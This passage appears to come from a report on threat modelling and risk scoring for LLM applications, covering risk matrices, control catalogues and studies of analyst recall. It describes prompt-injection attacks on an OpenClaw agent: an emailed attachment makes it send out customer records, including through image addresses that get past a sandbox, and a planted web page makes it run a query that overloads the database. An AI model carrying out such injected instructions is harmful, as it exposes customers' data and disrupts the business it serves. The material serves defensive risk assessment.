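A second matrix combines this likelihood with the impact.

| Scenario likelihood | Low impact | Moderate impact | High impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Moderate | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Low | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Van hamme and colleagues label a score of 9 Very High, 6 High, and 3 or 4 Moderate. Under their rule, new controls lower the score only if, for at least one objective, they reduce the likelihood of every route to it below the scenario's current likelihood. Because a maximum reflects only the most likely route, they also have analysts review all feasible routes before choosing controls.

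### Stealing customer data through OpenClaw

Van hamme and colleagues' case study is a developer who runs an online booking business alone and uses OpenClaw as an assistant. The developer sends it instructions through the messaging app Telegram, and a plugin lets it read and answer customers' emails. It can also run commands on the developer's computer and query the business's live database. They derived nine harmful scenarios from this setup and rated eight of them High impact.

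In the scenario they examine most closely, a dishonest customer with little technical skill emails an attachment containing hidden instructions. The agent reads the attachment, looks up other customers' records and sends them out. The attacker has two objectives, to manipulate the agent and to get the data out.

| Configuration | Manipulating the agent | Getting data out | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
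| Default | High | High | 9 |
| Sandbox with no network access | High | High | 9 |
| Sandbox, approved email recipients only, sanitised replies | High | Low | 3 |

The sandbox is a container that isolates the agent's commands from the network, so the agent can't send records out with curl, a command for contacting web addresses. But the email tool runs outside the container. The agent can also put the records in the address of an image in its Telegram reply, and Telegram loads the image automatically. The sandbox blocks neither route, so the maximum doesn't change.

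The last configuration closes these paths. The agent can email only approved recipients, and before a reply reaches Telegram, software removes or rewrites any web addresses that contain encoded data. The manipulation rating stays High because the agent has to read customers' emails and no filter reliably catches every injection. The lower of the High and Low ratings is Low, which gives a risk of 3 when the impact is High.

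The matrices support both scores of 9, because a route with a High residual likelihood comes out High whether the fit is Moderate or High. The score of 3 is less certain. It requires every way of getting data out to need at least moderate skill. If a route is easy enough to have a High fit for this customer, a Low residual likelihood comes out Moderate and the risk is 6. Van hamme and colleagues write that the attack needs no technical sophistication beyond a convincing message with embedded instructions, which suggests a High fit.

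They also mention that the agent's browser runs outside the container. If an injected instruction can make the browser open an address containing the records, neither added control stops it. A container with no network access normally can't reach a database outside it, so the developer would have to make a narrow exception for the database. The two added controls are clearly worthwhile, but on this evidence 6 is a safer score than 3.

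A second scenario uses the same database but needs different controls. A competitor plants instructions in a web page that the developer asks the agent to research. The agent then runs a query that pairs every booking with every other booking. With 100,000 bookings, the query would produce ten billion rows and the booking site would stop responding. In the paper, time limits on queries, a workload check before they run and a cap on connections reduce the risk from 9 to 3. Here too the matrices give 6 unless the query demands high skill, because the authors rate the competitor's capability as Moderate.

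### A mistaken update with no attacker

The third scenario is an accident. The developer asks the agent to cancel all unpaid bookings older than 90 days. The agent writes a valid database command but leaves out the condition "unpaid", so it cancels every booking older than 90 days. Customers receive cancellation notices, the payment software tries to refund completed transactions, and the revenue reports are wrong.

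This happens only if the model writes a wrong command and the database carries it out. Van hamme and colleagues rate the first Moderate and, because the agent has unrestricted write access, the second High. The lower rating, Moderate, combined with High impact gives a risk of 6. If the agent connects through a read-only database role, the second rating falls to Low and the risk to 3. The network sandbox doesn't reduce this risk because the agent needs the database to do its job.

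For accidents, Van hamme and colleagues cap the likelihood at how often the mistake occurs by itself. This is sensible, since a lack of controls doesn't make the model err more often. Without the cap, the ordinary matrix would have given a High likelihood and a starting risk of 9. Their impact table rates accidental damage to the database as Moderate, but the scenario's impact score is the highest rating from any source, so the starting risk of 6 combines an accident's likelihood with an attacker's impact. With the accident's own impact rating, the risk would fall from 4 to 2.

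The read-only role stops the agent from doing what the developer asked. Van hamme and colleagues suggest an alternative in which the database holds the change until a person confirms it. The person should see how many bookings the command would cancel, since a wrong command can look right. The read-only role protects the data only if the agent can't get around it. In this setup, the agent's workspace includes a file with the live database's credentials, so the developer would also have to move that file or limit those credentials.

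The shop's copilot could make a similar mistake by refunding a whole £38 order when only a £6 mug arrived broken. Ana owns the order and the amount is under £40, so the refund would pass the API's checks. Ana would also have to confirm the refund, but she would have little reason to object. The API could catch the error by comparing the refund with the price of the item she reported broken.

### Comparing bundles of controls

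A team usually has several possible controls and can't afford them all. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* compares bundles of controls for the health assistant that Nagaraja and Bahsi analysed with STRIDE. The assistant answers questions from patients and clinicians, retrieves health records and calls outside tools such as translators. The attackers aim to interfere with medical procedures, leak records or block access to them. A companion study, *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (2026), rates each risk by its most plausible attack path, using scales for likelihood and impact.

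The later paper replaces the likelihood scale with part of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a standard way of rating software flaws. For each step in an attack, Nagaraja and Bahsi found a published flaw of a similar kind and borrowed its ratings. The exploitability of a step, or how easy it is to carry out, is

*E = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI*

The four factors are numbers from a standard table that represent where the attacker must be (AV), how complex the attack is (AC), what privileges it requires (PR) and whether another person has to do something (UI). A simple attack over the internet that needs no privileges and no action from anyone else scores 3.89.

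Each attack path has preconditions, which give the attacker a foothold, and an execution step. To inject a prompt, for example, the attacker might first steal a login, infect a user's computer, misuse a legitimate account, steal a key or intercept traffic. As in MATRA, the path's exploitability is the lower of the execution step's score and the highest score among the alternative preconditions. Impact is added only once, at the goal. For prompt injection, an exploitability of 3.89 plus an impact of 3.60 gives 7.49, which CVSS rounds up to 7.5 out of 10.

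Nagaraja and Bahsi then recalculated the prompt injection path with four bundles of controls. The cost levels run from 1 (a minor configuration change) to 4 (an organisation-wide programme).

| Bundle | Preconditions | Execution | Path | Score | Cost levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added controls | 3.89 | 3.89 | 3.89 | 7.5 | |
| Tie sessions to approved devices | 2.84 | 3.89 | 2.84 | 6.5 | 3 |
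| Harden all five preconditions | 1.62 | 2.22 | 1.62 | 5.3 | 2–3 |
| Clean up and separate prompt text | 3.89 | 2.22 | 2.22 | 5.9 | 1–3 |
| Harden all preconditions and require human approval | 1.62 | 1.62 | 1.62 | 5.3 | 2–4 |

Tying sessions to devices makes an infected computer less useful to an attacker, who can still steal a login or misuse an account. Hardening all the preconditions lowers the score further. Adding human approval as well is expensive and leaves the score at 5.3, because the hardened preconditions already limit the path. Nagaraja and Bahsi consider this a strength of the method, since it helps teams avoid "double-paying" for protection. They would still use approval as a last safeguard for high-impact clinical actions.

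Although the paper asks which controls work best under a budget, it never sets one. It compares these preset bundles, and its cost levels are ranks, so a team can't add them up to see whether it can afford a bundle. Malacaria and Zhang (2026), in *Structured but Fragile*, set out the budgeted version of the problem. The defender chooses a set of controls *s* that costs no more than the budget, and the attacker then takes the path most likely to succeed:

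*choose s to minimise the maximum, across all paths, of the product of the success probabilities of each step*

In Malacaria and Zhang's small example, an attacker can reach a database directly or go through a router or a workstation first. The budget allows two of four controls. Any pair that leaves the direct route unprotected is useless, because the model assumes that an unprotected step always succeeds. Checking every combination is impractical on large networks, but the solver they use can typically find the best set for 20,000 points in under four minutes. It is harder to know how effective each control is. Malacaria and Zhang acknowledge that nobody can observe this, and they call a set optimal only under the model's assumed numbers.

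### How far to trust the scores

All of these scores depend on someone's judgement. Van hamme and colleagues accept this, but reply that their scales are deliberately coarse and that a reviewer can check the rating of every route. They suggest using attack tests and operating logs to improve the ratings. A published scoring system doesn't remove the judgement either. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2023) surveyed 196 professional CVSS users and found that they rated common flaws inconsistently, including on attack vector and user interaction, which are both factors in the exploitability formula. For the health assistant, an analyst also has to decide which published flaw resembles an attack on a language model.

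There isn't much experience yet to help correct these judgements. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts about AI risks in general, found that they disagreed more about risks with no historical record. Asking language models for ratings may introduce a different bias. In *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment* (2026), five models put most of their ratings at the bottom of the scale, unlike the human experts.

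#### Coarse scales

Labels such as Low and High rank risks but don't measure the distance between them. Replacing the labels with numbers doesn't add that information, so a risk of 6 isn't twice a risk of 3. Krisper (2021) objects in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* that multiplying such labels, even as numbers, has no mathematical basis.

Matrices can also put risks in the wrong order. Krisper repeats an example in which one fuel leak spills an ounce five times an hour and another spills ten pounds once a week. A US military matrix ranks the second leak higher, although the first spills 52.5 pounds a week.

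The shop could make the same error with MATRA's matrix. Twenty false claims of £39 a day cost £5,460 a week, but if the team rates each claim separately, as High likelihood and Low impact, the score is only 3. A single £1,000 fraud each month might be rated Moderate for both and score 4. The team can avoid this by estimating the total loss over a month. Krisper would replace the labels with ranges of actual values, then simulate the possible losses. That is feasible for refunds, because the shop has records and spending limits, but much harder for a leak of customers' addresses.

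Different attacks can also get the same score. In the health assistant, 13 of the 15 attack branches scored exactly 7.5. Nagaraja and Bahsi attribute this to their deliberate choices to concentrate on attacks that are easy to carry out over a network and to give each goal one High impact. They argue that the trees still show where each attack can be stopped, and that the change in score after adding controls matters more than the starting score. This is a fair defence of the trees, but the tied scores still give a team little help in deciding which of the 13 to treat first.

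In MATRA, a scenario with High impact can't score below 3, however unlikely it becomes. Once it reaches 3, further controls that reduce its likelihood don't change the score.

#### Several routes and shared failures

The minimum-of-maximums rule doesn't account for the number of routes, so it can underestimate the chance of a successful attack. If an attacker tries three independent routes to an objective and each works 30% of the time, the chance that at least one works is about 66%, but the maximum is 30%. Taking the minimum can also overestimate the chance of success. If an attacker achieves each of two independent objectives 50% of the time, they achieve both 25% of the time, but the minimum is 50%.

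If the scores are treated as probabilities, the maximum is the lowest possible chance that at least one route works, and the minimum is the highest possible chance that all the objectives succeed. A score that combines them could therefore be too low or too high. Van hamme and colleagues concede that their rule may underestimate risk when several moderate routes interact. They think looking at the full set of routes partly compensates for this, and they leave a more formal treatment to future work.

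Controls may also fail together. If two filters each miss 10% of attacks independently, 1% of attacks get past both. If every attack that gets past one also gets past the other, 10% get past both, and the second filter adds nothing. Malacaria and Zhang multiply the effects of controls, assuming the controls work independently. Karim, Sitharaman and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk*, allow multiplication only as an approximation and say that analysts must model overlapping controls jointly. They measure the effectiveness of a set of controls by dividing the probability of catastrophe without it by the probability with it, which they calculate by simulating how the system moves between states such as "compromised", "detected" and "contained".

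That captures overlap, provided the analyst knows how often the system moves between states. It can also produce figures that look more exact than they are. A warehouse robot in their paper has a residual risk of 2,563,283, which has no unit and is useful only for comparison with other scores.

The health assistant's scores have a less obvious flaw. Nagaraja and Bahsi treat the execution step as complex if at least half of the preconditions are complex. They call their handling of ties conservative, but higher complexity lowers the score, so it favours the defender. The rule also means that adding a difficult precondition to the list can lower a path's score, even though the attacker can still use the easier ones.

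For a small team, the most practical check is to change each uncertain rating by one grade and see whether the decision changes. In the OpenClaw case, rating the customer's skill differently raises the final risk from 3 to 6. A developer who would accept a 3 but not a 6 should test each route by trying to send fake customer records out through it.

### Deciding what to do with the remaining risk

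Residual risk is the risk that remains once the controls are in place. The team can answer Shostack's third question, "What are we going to do about it?", in four ways, which OWASP calls mitigate, eliminate, transfer and accept. It can use more than one for the same threat.

| Treatment | Meaning | Example in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Mitigate | Make the harm less likely or less severe | Limit automatic refunds to £800 a day |
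| Avoid | Change the plan so that the risk disappears | Leave refunds to employees |
| Transfer | Have someone else bear some of the loss | Buy insurance against fraud |
| Accept | Bear the possible loss without further action | Budget for small false claims |

Teams tend to give avoidance too little attention because they treat the planned features as fixed. If few customers use automatic refunds, dropping the feature might cost less than protecting it.

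Risk transfer is easy to overestimate. An insurer can repay stolen money, but it can't make leaked addresses private again, and customers will still blame the shop. OWASP's examples of transfer include hosting a model with a cloud provider that has strong security, transfer learning, and federated learning. The last two are ways of training models and don't by themselves shift losses to anyone else.

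Acceptance makes sense when treating a risk would cost more than the harm it might do. The person who accepts it should have authority over the money or data at stake, and should see the largest possible loss as well as the score. OWASP recommends a risk register that lists each risk with its severity, treatment, owner and status. Keeping the parts of the score separate there too would help the shop see which risks have gone up if a control later breaks. *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (2026) distinguishes likelihood, impact, active controls and the exposure left after those controls, and warns that people often merge them.

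The same paper uses risk scores to rank actions that the system's hard rules already permit, and never to relax those rules. The shop should do the same. If customers must never see each other's orders, a low score for one kind of leak is no reason to allow it.

OWASP considers a system secure enough when the company can transfer, avoid or accept every identified risk, after adding controls if necessary. That depends on how much loss the company will tolerate, so two companies with identical copilots could reasonably make different decisions.

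### Dividing duties with the model's supplier

Some controls are out of the shop's reach because another company runs the model. OWASP distinguishes three arrangements.

| Arrangement | What the company using the model must look after |
|---|---|
| A supplier hosts the model | The application around it, including prompts, permissions, output and monitoring |
| The company runs someone else's model | All of that, plus choosing the model, checking that nobody has altered its files, isolating it, and keeping it patched and supplied with computing power |
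| The company trains or adapts a model | All of that, plus the training data, the training process, testing and the decision to release |

If a company fine-tunes a model that a supplier hosts, the two share the duties. One product can combine several arrangements, so OWASP advises recording responsibilities for each component. For example, the shop might rent its chat model but run its own embedding model for document search. By default, whoever builds and deploys the system is responsible, and any exception needs an agreement with the supplier.

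Prompt injection shows why the division of responsibility between supplier and shop has to be specific. The supplier can train the model to resist hostile instructions, but only the shop can limit what its order API will do when the model follows one. OWASP suggests that a company first ask whether the supplier's protection against direct injection is adequate for the harm it is worried about. Published tests may answer this, and if they don't, the company can arrange its own, based on what would count as harm in its product.

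Assigning a duty to a supplier doesn't show that the supplier fulfils it. OWASP recommends checks such as regular audits, but a small shop is unlikely to get an audit of a large AI company. OWASP also notes that suppliers tend to say little about their defences. If the shop asks and can't get a clear answer, it can accept the risk, add its own protection or choose another supplier. For example, if the shop isn't sure how long the supplier keeps prompts, a simple protection is to remove addresses and phone numbers from its prompts.

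Contracts matter for problems that began before the shop became a customer, as the supplier may have trained its model on poisoned, confidential or copyrighted material. OWASP considers the supplier responsible for this material but not necessarily accountable for it, so the shop should check the licence and warranties to see who would pay. Even a good contract leaves some risks, such as a government ordering the supplier to keep customers' prompts as evidence.

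The shop also needs to know when the supplier changes the model. Test results apply to a particular model version and configuration, and OWASP advises recording both with each result. A new version might resist injection better but make more mistakes with refunds. The shop should repeat its tests before switching and update any likelihood ratings that relied on the old results.

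## Published threat and control lists for standard designs

Many companies want an assistant like the shop's copilot, which searches documents and looks up records. Someone can model this common design once and publish its threats and controls. Each team then only has to examine how its own system differs from the published design, instead of working out the same threats from scratch.

Microsoft has published a security plan of this kind for Retail-mart, a fictional retailer whose chat service answers from retrieved documents. The shop could start from that plan and focus on what its own copilot adds, such as tickets written by strangers and a connection to the order API. This saves work only if the published plan is sound and the team notices every difference that matters.

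### From one bank design to a general catalogue

The Fintech Open Source Foundation (FINOS), the financial-services arm of the Linux Foundation, has been building a shared list of threats and controls for banks since 2024. According to early project notes in its *AI Governance Framework*, threats depend on a system's architecture and what the bank uses it for. The group started with a diagram of a language model that retrieves a bank's documents, then used threat modelling to find mitigations, its word for controls.

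FINOS (2024) announced the first draft that October. The entries still showed which design they came from. FINOS's early 2025 draft *Unauthorized Access and Data Leaks* covered vector stores (databases that hold embeddings) almost entirely and began with "TODO: Make this non-vector store specific". By June 2025 the group had a general catalogue. In *AI Governance Framework v1 Released*, Eberhardt (2025) counted 34 risks and mitigations, mapped to seven outside references such as the EU AI Act and the OWASP Top 10.

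Removing the original design made the entries useful to more banks, but each bank then had to work out which entries applied to it. Contributors soon raised this problem. In vicenteherrera's *Example use cases for AI Governance Framework*, one asked for worked examples like the group's original diagram. In chamindra's *Apply GenAI to threat model use-cases and reference architectures*, another proposed using a language model to pick the most relevant entries for a given design.

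FINOS (2025) added six pairs of risks and mitigations for AI agents in version 2 of its catalogue in November 2025, for a total of 46. FINOS (2026) lists 24 risks and 25 mitigations in version 3, dated 26 October 2026. The newest risk concerns "skills", packages of instructions and code that people install to extend a coding assistant. Eleven of the risks are operational, including hallucination, bias and staff using a model for tasks nobody tested it on. The catalogue therefore covers confident wrong answers, which STRIDE and OWASP's decision tree leave out.

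### One risk and its controls

FINOS's *Information Leaked to Vector Store* describes six problems with the index behind a retrieval system. Attackers may recover text from embeddings or plant misleading ones. The index may have loose access rules, unencrypted data or no audit log. Attackers may also use membership inference to find out whether the index contains particular information. For example, an attacker could turn the sentence "Company A to acquire Company B" into an embedding and probe a bank's index for a close match. A match would suggest that the bank is discussing the takeover, even if the attacker hasn't read any of its documents.

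FINOS lists part of this risk as a specific threat in a separate catalogue for multi-agent systems. FINOS's *Vector-store access-control, encryption, and audit gaps* links that threat to three controls.

| Control | What it requires | What it could mean for the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Data quality and classification | Label data by sensitivity and enforce handling rules | Mark employees' notes on tickets as staff-only |
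| Encryption at rest | Encrypt the vector store and the source documents | A stolen disk reveals no tickets |
| Preserving source access controls | Carry the source's permissions into retrieval | Search only the customer's own tickets and published articles |

The threat includes missing audit logs, but none of the three controls requires logging. Another part of the catalogue may well cover logging, since the design has a monitoring layer, but a team that works through only this entry would miss it.

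FINOS says the last control is hard because source systems have different permission models, and a rule that protects one paragraph may be lost when the software splits the document into chunks. It strongly discourages telling the model in its prompt who may see what. This is good advice, but the shop's team still has to design its own owner labels, search filter and live permission check.

### Attaching threats to a design

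FINOS then returned to specific designs in its *AI Reference Architecture Library*, which sets out a plan to draw standard architectures for financial firms and threat-model each one using the framework's risks and mitigations. The group chose to start with single-agent and multi-agent systems and scheduled the design work to begin in January 2026. It also wanted to agree on basic terms, including the difference between a "risk" and a "threat".

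FINOS's catalogue, the *Multi-Agent Reference Architecture*, contains the vector-store threat. In August 2026 its development build listed 32 threats, 23 controls and 25 capabilities, which are things the system can do, such as searching by meaning. The design's layers include user interaction, the agents, their knowledge, the model, MCP tool servers and monitoring. Each threat links to the capability it endangers and the framework risk behind it. A team can use the capabilities to select threats. For example, if a copilot searches only by keyword and has no vector store, its team can set aside the vector-store threat but still has to protect the documents.

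The controls include checkable requirements. One is that the gateway "MUST include an AI firewall", meaning software that screens text entering and leaving the model. FINOS applies this requirement at every sensitivity level from public to highly restricted, so a team can't use the levels to decide whether it needs a firewall.

#### Architecture as code

An architecture diagram in a document soon stops matching the system. To address this, FINOS offers CALM (Common Architecture Language Model), a format for describing an architecture in a machine-readable file. FINOS's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a response to a Financial Stability Board consultation, explains that teams can attach controls to individual components in the file.

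For the shop, the file would list the orchestrator, the order API and the connection between them. The team could give that connection a control that requires a credential tied to the signed-in customer. FINOS's *Governance as Code* describes a process in which software checks the controls on every build before anything ships. If a programmer added a second connection to the order API without the control, the check could stop the release.

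The company can also compare the running system with the approved version in the file, which could reveal leftovers such as a forgotten refund tool. One session at the Open Source in Finance Forum (2026) covered turning the multi-agent threat model into a platform that teams can deploy, with software that detects and corrects such drift.

These checks depend on what people put in the file. A build check can confirm that a connection has a control attached, but showing that the control works requires a separate test. The check also won't flag delivery notes as a source of hostile text if nobody recorded that customers write them. A draft *STRIDE Threat Model* (2025), which a tool generated from a CALM file, found two critical threats without mitigations in a system whose components, connections and data flows already had FINOS mitigations.

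### NIST's unfinished overlays

NIST's Special Publication 800-53 is a large catalogue of security and privacy controls for information systems of every kind. An overlay adapts it to one type of system by selecting the relevant controls and adding guidance. NIST (2025) proposed a series of overlays for AI in a concept paper that August, divided into five use cases:

- adapting and using generative AI, as an assistant or language model
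- using and fine-tuning predictive AI
- using a single AI agent
- using several AI agents together
- security controls for AI developers

A copilot can fall under more than one of these. According to ExecutiveGov, the concept paper's examples of agent systems include an enterprise copilot that creates calendar entries. The shop's copilot would presumably count as an assistant while it only answers from documents, and as a single agent once it can pay refunds. With read-only order lookups, it falls between the two, and the team might need both overlays.

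Neither overlay exists yet, even as a draft. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, a project page updated on 20 October 2026, offers the concept paper and an annotated outline from January 2026. The outline covers predictive AI, which forecasts or classifies rather than holding conversations. Digital Health Insights reported that NIST expected to publish its first draft overlay for comment early in fiscal 2026, which ended in September. The October update changed the project's name because an executive order now requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". The overlays may be listed under the old abbreviation, COSAiS, or the new one, COSIS.

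A team that has to follow SP 800-53 can use the existing controls, but must do the adapting itself.

### Microsoft's list for a retrieval chat service

Microsoft's Retail-mart plan is much closer to the shop's design. A customer's question goes from the chat page to a backend application, which identifies what the customer wants. A routing service passes the question to a search bot, which retrieves documents and has a model summarise them. Microsoft numbers the data flows and records how each connection encrypts data and authenticates the services at either end.

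The threat list is less specific to this architecture than its format suggests. Its first seven threats come from OWASP's 2025 Top 10, in the same order. Microsoft names the affected components for each threat, but it lists the same five components for five of the first eight threats, so a team can't tell from this where to put a control.

The mitigations are also uneven. Under prompt injection, Microsoft sensibly recommends limiting the model's access to backend systems and requiring human approval for high-risk actions. The same list includes detailed settings for encrypting network traffic, which stops someone from altering a message on its way to the server but doesn't stop a hostile ticket submitted through the normal form. The list doesn't indicate which controls matter most.

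The most useful warning for the shop is in the notes on data flows. Microsoft says that role assignments in its search service can't limit results by user, so developers have to add filters that remove documents the user isn't allowed to see. A team that copied only the threats and mitigations would get general advice about strict access control and miss this limitation.

### A review that tags threats by deployment

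In *LLM in the Middle*, Moia, Sanz and colleagues (2025) searched the research literature, found 2,217 references and kept 198 that propose attacks or defences. They gave each threat a severity level and tagged it with the kinds of deployment it affects, including chatbots, retrieval systems, agents and models built into other applications.

They also tagged design choices, such as what resources the model can reach and where its input comes from. These tags capture differences that deployment type alone can miss. Two retrieval copilots may look alike on a diagram even though employees write all the documents for one and strangers write half of them for the other. The shop's team could look up the threats for chatbots and retrieval systems, then use the input and resource tags to find those that deserve more attention.

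Severity levels in a literature review can't account for the shop's own losses. The team can use them to decide what to examine first, but should still score each scenario itself.

### The lists applied to one copilot

The version of the shop's copilot that has retrieval and read-only order lookups is a fair test because it combines two common designs. The table compares the FINOS framework with Microsoft's plan.

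| Threat to the shop | FINOS framework, version 3 | Microsoft's plan | Work left to the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| The search returns another customer's ticket | Loose access controls on the vector store | Filters by user, in the notes on data flows | Label every chunk and keep the labels current |
| The copilot looks up someone else's order | An agent bypassing authorisation | Excessive agency; run tools with the user's rights | Write the ownership check in the order API |
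| A delivery note contains instructions | Indirect injection; one tool's output corrupting the next call | Indirect injection from websites and files | Notice that customers write delivery notes |
| A link or image sends data out | Data theft through injection, with no mention of links or images in that entry | Encoding output to stop scripts; controls on outbound traffic | Ignore addresses the model writes, on the chat page and in the help desk |
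| The copilot invents a return deadline | Hallucination | Retrieval as a remedy, under poisoning | Answer from one approved article |
| Someone runs up a huge bill | "Denial of wallet" | Rate limits and caps on actions | Choose the limits |

The team would have found nearly every threat here in either list. Most of the engineering is in the last column, which depends on facts about the shop that neither publisher could know. The data-theft row has the biggest gap, because a team could tick "prompt injection" in either list and never check whether the help desk loads images.

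The shop can also drop some entries from the FINOS framework, such as those on trading agents and banking rules. It can drop more from the multi-agent catalogue, since it has only one model and no agents that could mislead each other. Google publishes a control list that marks whether the company that creates a model or the company that uses it can implement each control. The shop could use this list when dividing duties with its supplier.

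Some entries leave the team to choose between options. FINOS offers four levels of record-keeping for an agent's decisions, from almost no retention to a full audit trail. The level that records inputs, tool calls and outcomes would probably be enough for the shop's order lookups. The next level up costs more and also logs the model's explanation of its reasoning before each tool call, but FINOS cautions in its consultation response that such explanations may not reflect what the model actually did.

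### Speed, age and local differences

Reusing an approved design plausibly speeds up approval, but there is little documented evidence that it does. FINOS reports that banks using CALM can approve an architecture pattern once and then approve systems built on it in significantly less time. It gives no figures in that response, and it is promoting its own project. Faster approval also doesn't ensure better analysis, and a flaw in the approved pattern would pass quickly into every system that uses it.

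The claim that published lists bring consistency is easier to defend. When a bank and its supplier use the same name for a control, they can compare evidence without translating between two private lists. Maintainers can also research a change once for everyone. For example, in April 2026, US banking regulators excluded generative and agentic AI from their guidance on managing model risk. Version 3 of the framework records the change and lists other rules that still apply, which saves each bank some of the work of finding them.

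Shared lists go out of date in small ways that are easy to miss. In version 3, the entry on agents bypassing authorisation cites OWASP's "LLM03" for excessive agency, but the entry on skills still uses the 2025 numbering and cites the same code for supply chain. Someone who copied only the code into a risk register could record the wrong threat. Microsoft's plan still names GPT-3.5 as its model. The shop should record the edition of every entry it borrows so it can later check what has changed.

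Generic entries are a harder problem because they look complete. A FINOS workshop guide for its cloud catalogues has contributors ask ChatGPT for a service's common threats and give it an existing threat file as an example. This produces consistent entries quickly, but it probably favours threats that resemble those already on file. Generic controls can also mislead. The shop could install an AI firewall, meet the catalogue's requirement and still be open to an attack like EchoLeak, which got past Microsoft's injection classifier.

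The most serious errors are likely to come from unnoticed differences between a company's system and the standard design. FINOS gives the example of MCP servers. A remote server runs its code on someone else's machine, and the company can authenticate it and inspect the traffic. Many MCP servers run on the user's computer, typically without authentication and with all of that user's privileges. FINOS warns against assuming that its controls for MCP servers protect these local ones, even though both kinds use the same protocol and might look identical on a diagram.

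To find such differences, the shop's team can compare the published design with its own. In each design, it should check who can write to each data store, whose credentials the software uses for each connection, where the code runs, and where the model's text ends up. For example, a second employee's approval may be an adequate control in a published design where employees write every document, but it won't work for the shop's tickets.

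## How complete and how slow expert-led threat modelling is

The shop's team could work through its diagram, compare it with every published list and still not know how many threats it had missed. Researchers have tried to measure this by having people, mostly students, analyse a design and comparing the threats they found with a list prepared by specialists. Only one study has clear figures on missed threats, and its participants found about a third of the threats.

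### Precision and recall

Precision is the share of listed threats that are real. Recall is the share of real threats that the team listed. If TP is the number of real threats on the list (true positives), FP the number of false ones on it (false positives) and FN the number of real threats missing from it (false negatives), then

*precision = TP / (TP + FP)*

*recall = TP / (TP + FN)*

Suppose the shop's team lists 20 threats, of which 16 are real, and misses another 24 real ones. Its precision is 16/20, or 0.80, and its recall is 16/40, or 0.40. Judging the list takes both figures, because the team could get perfect precision by listing one obvious threat, or very high recall by listing everything it can imagine. The team wastes time when precision is low and leaves real threats without controls when recall is low.

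Reviewers can measure precision by checking each entry on the list, but to measure recall they also have to know about the threats that nobody listed. If someone later discovers ten more ways to attack the shop, the team's recall falls to 16/50, or 0.32, although its list hasn't changed. Mbaka and Tuma (2024), in *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models*, write that threat analysis has no "definition-of-done" and no guarantee of completeness. Practitioners therefore often waste time rechecking the material to convince themselves that they haven't missed anything important.

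Experimenters measure recall against a reference list they write themselves, so it measures agreement with the people who wrote the list. Deciding which threats are false also takes judgement. Mbaka and Tuma mixed real threats with an equal number of bogus ones for an experiment on checking threats, which they piloted with 41 master's students. In one of the bogus threats, an outsider without an account submits code to a GitHub repository. They explain that branch protection rules prevent this, but the repository's owner has to set those rules up.

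A company without a reference list can roughly estimate how many threats it has missed by having two people list threats separately. If one finds 20 real threats, the other finds 15, and 10 are on both lists, the estimated total is 20 × 15 / 10, or 30. Together they have found 25, so about five are still missing. This assumes the two lists are independent. If both people rely on STRIDE and neither considers that the copilot could give wrong answers, the estimate will be too low.

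### What student teams found and missed

Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, in *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, observed 57 master's students over three years of a university course. In the first two years, 41 students in ten teams analysed an online publishing system for newspapers, using about 50 pages of documentation. They had to assume the system had no login checks, logging or encrypted connections. Each team chose all or part of the system, drew a data-flow diagram, applied STRIDE using a threat catalogue, and reported its findings. The teams started in a four-hour lab session and had about ten days to finish at home.

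On average, a team worked 25.1 hours, found 21.1 real threats, listed 4.9 false ones and missed 38.7. Average precision was 0.81 and recall was 0.36. The students found 1.8 real threats per hour, or 0.9 when the time spent writing them up is included.

The best team found 53 threats and missed two, but also listed 15 false ones. The weakest found eight and missed 52. Spending more time didn't lead teams to find more threats, but teams that rated the search as harder did find more. Scandariato and colleagues suggest that those teams may have understood the task better. The researchers also had the impression that students didn't realise how much they had missed, so a team's confidence in its list is poor evidence that the list is complete.

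The recall figure may be too high. Scandariato and colleagues counted a threat as missed only if it was in their catalogue, and a team had to mention each kind of threat only once. A team that noticed eavesdropping on one connection got full credit even if it overlooked a more exposed connection.

In the third year, 16 students in four teams added login and permission controls to the system before applying STRIDE. Their diagrams had 47 elements on average, compared with 14 earlier, and the work took 73.75 hours per team. Recall fell slightly, and the number of real threats found per hour fell to 0.5. With only four teams, these declines could be due to chance.

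Other students did worse on precision. In *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants*, Mbaka and Tuma (2022) had 45 master's students, nearly all in pairs, analyse a home monitoring system in about two hours. Some used STRIDE per element, and the rest used STRIDE per interaction, in which analysts go through the exchanges between elements instead. The original experiment had 110 students in larger teams.

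| Study | Real threats per hour | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scandariato and colleagues, years one and two | 1.8 per person | 0.81 | 0.36 |
| Scandariato and colleagues, year three | 0.5 per person | 0.76 | 0.31 |
| Original experiment, per element | 4.35 per team | 0.62 | Significant difference between the variants |
| Original experiment, per interaction | 3.27 per team | 0.58 | Significant difference between the variants |
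| Mbaka and Tuma, per element | 2.5 per pair | 0.40 | Not measured |
| Mbaka and Tuma, per interaction | 3.57 per pair | 0.43 | Not measured |

The speeds are closer when adjusted for team size, at roughly one or two real threats per person per hour except in the third year of the earlier study. Neither experiment found a significant difference in speed or precision between the variants. Mbaka and Tuma reported low precision partly because they counted any entry without a description as false. One pair listed 70 threats, 63 of which were counted as false.

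Professionals may do better than students. Mbaka and Tuma mention research that reported very high accuracy for 25 practitioners using a different technique, but accuracy doesn't measure how many threats they overlooked. The students in the publishing study also had more training than most practitioners at Microsoft, who had at most two hours.

An incomplete analysis can still improve a design. Before using STRIDE, the third-year teams neglected login security, even though their instructions asked for it. Afterwards, they called for hard-to-guess passwords, expiring sessions and encrypted transmission of login details. Scandariato and colleagues present this as a preliminary observation because they had no comparison group.

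### Whether the diagram helps

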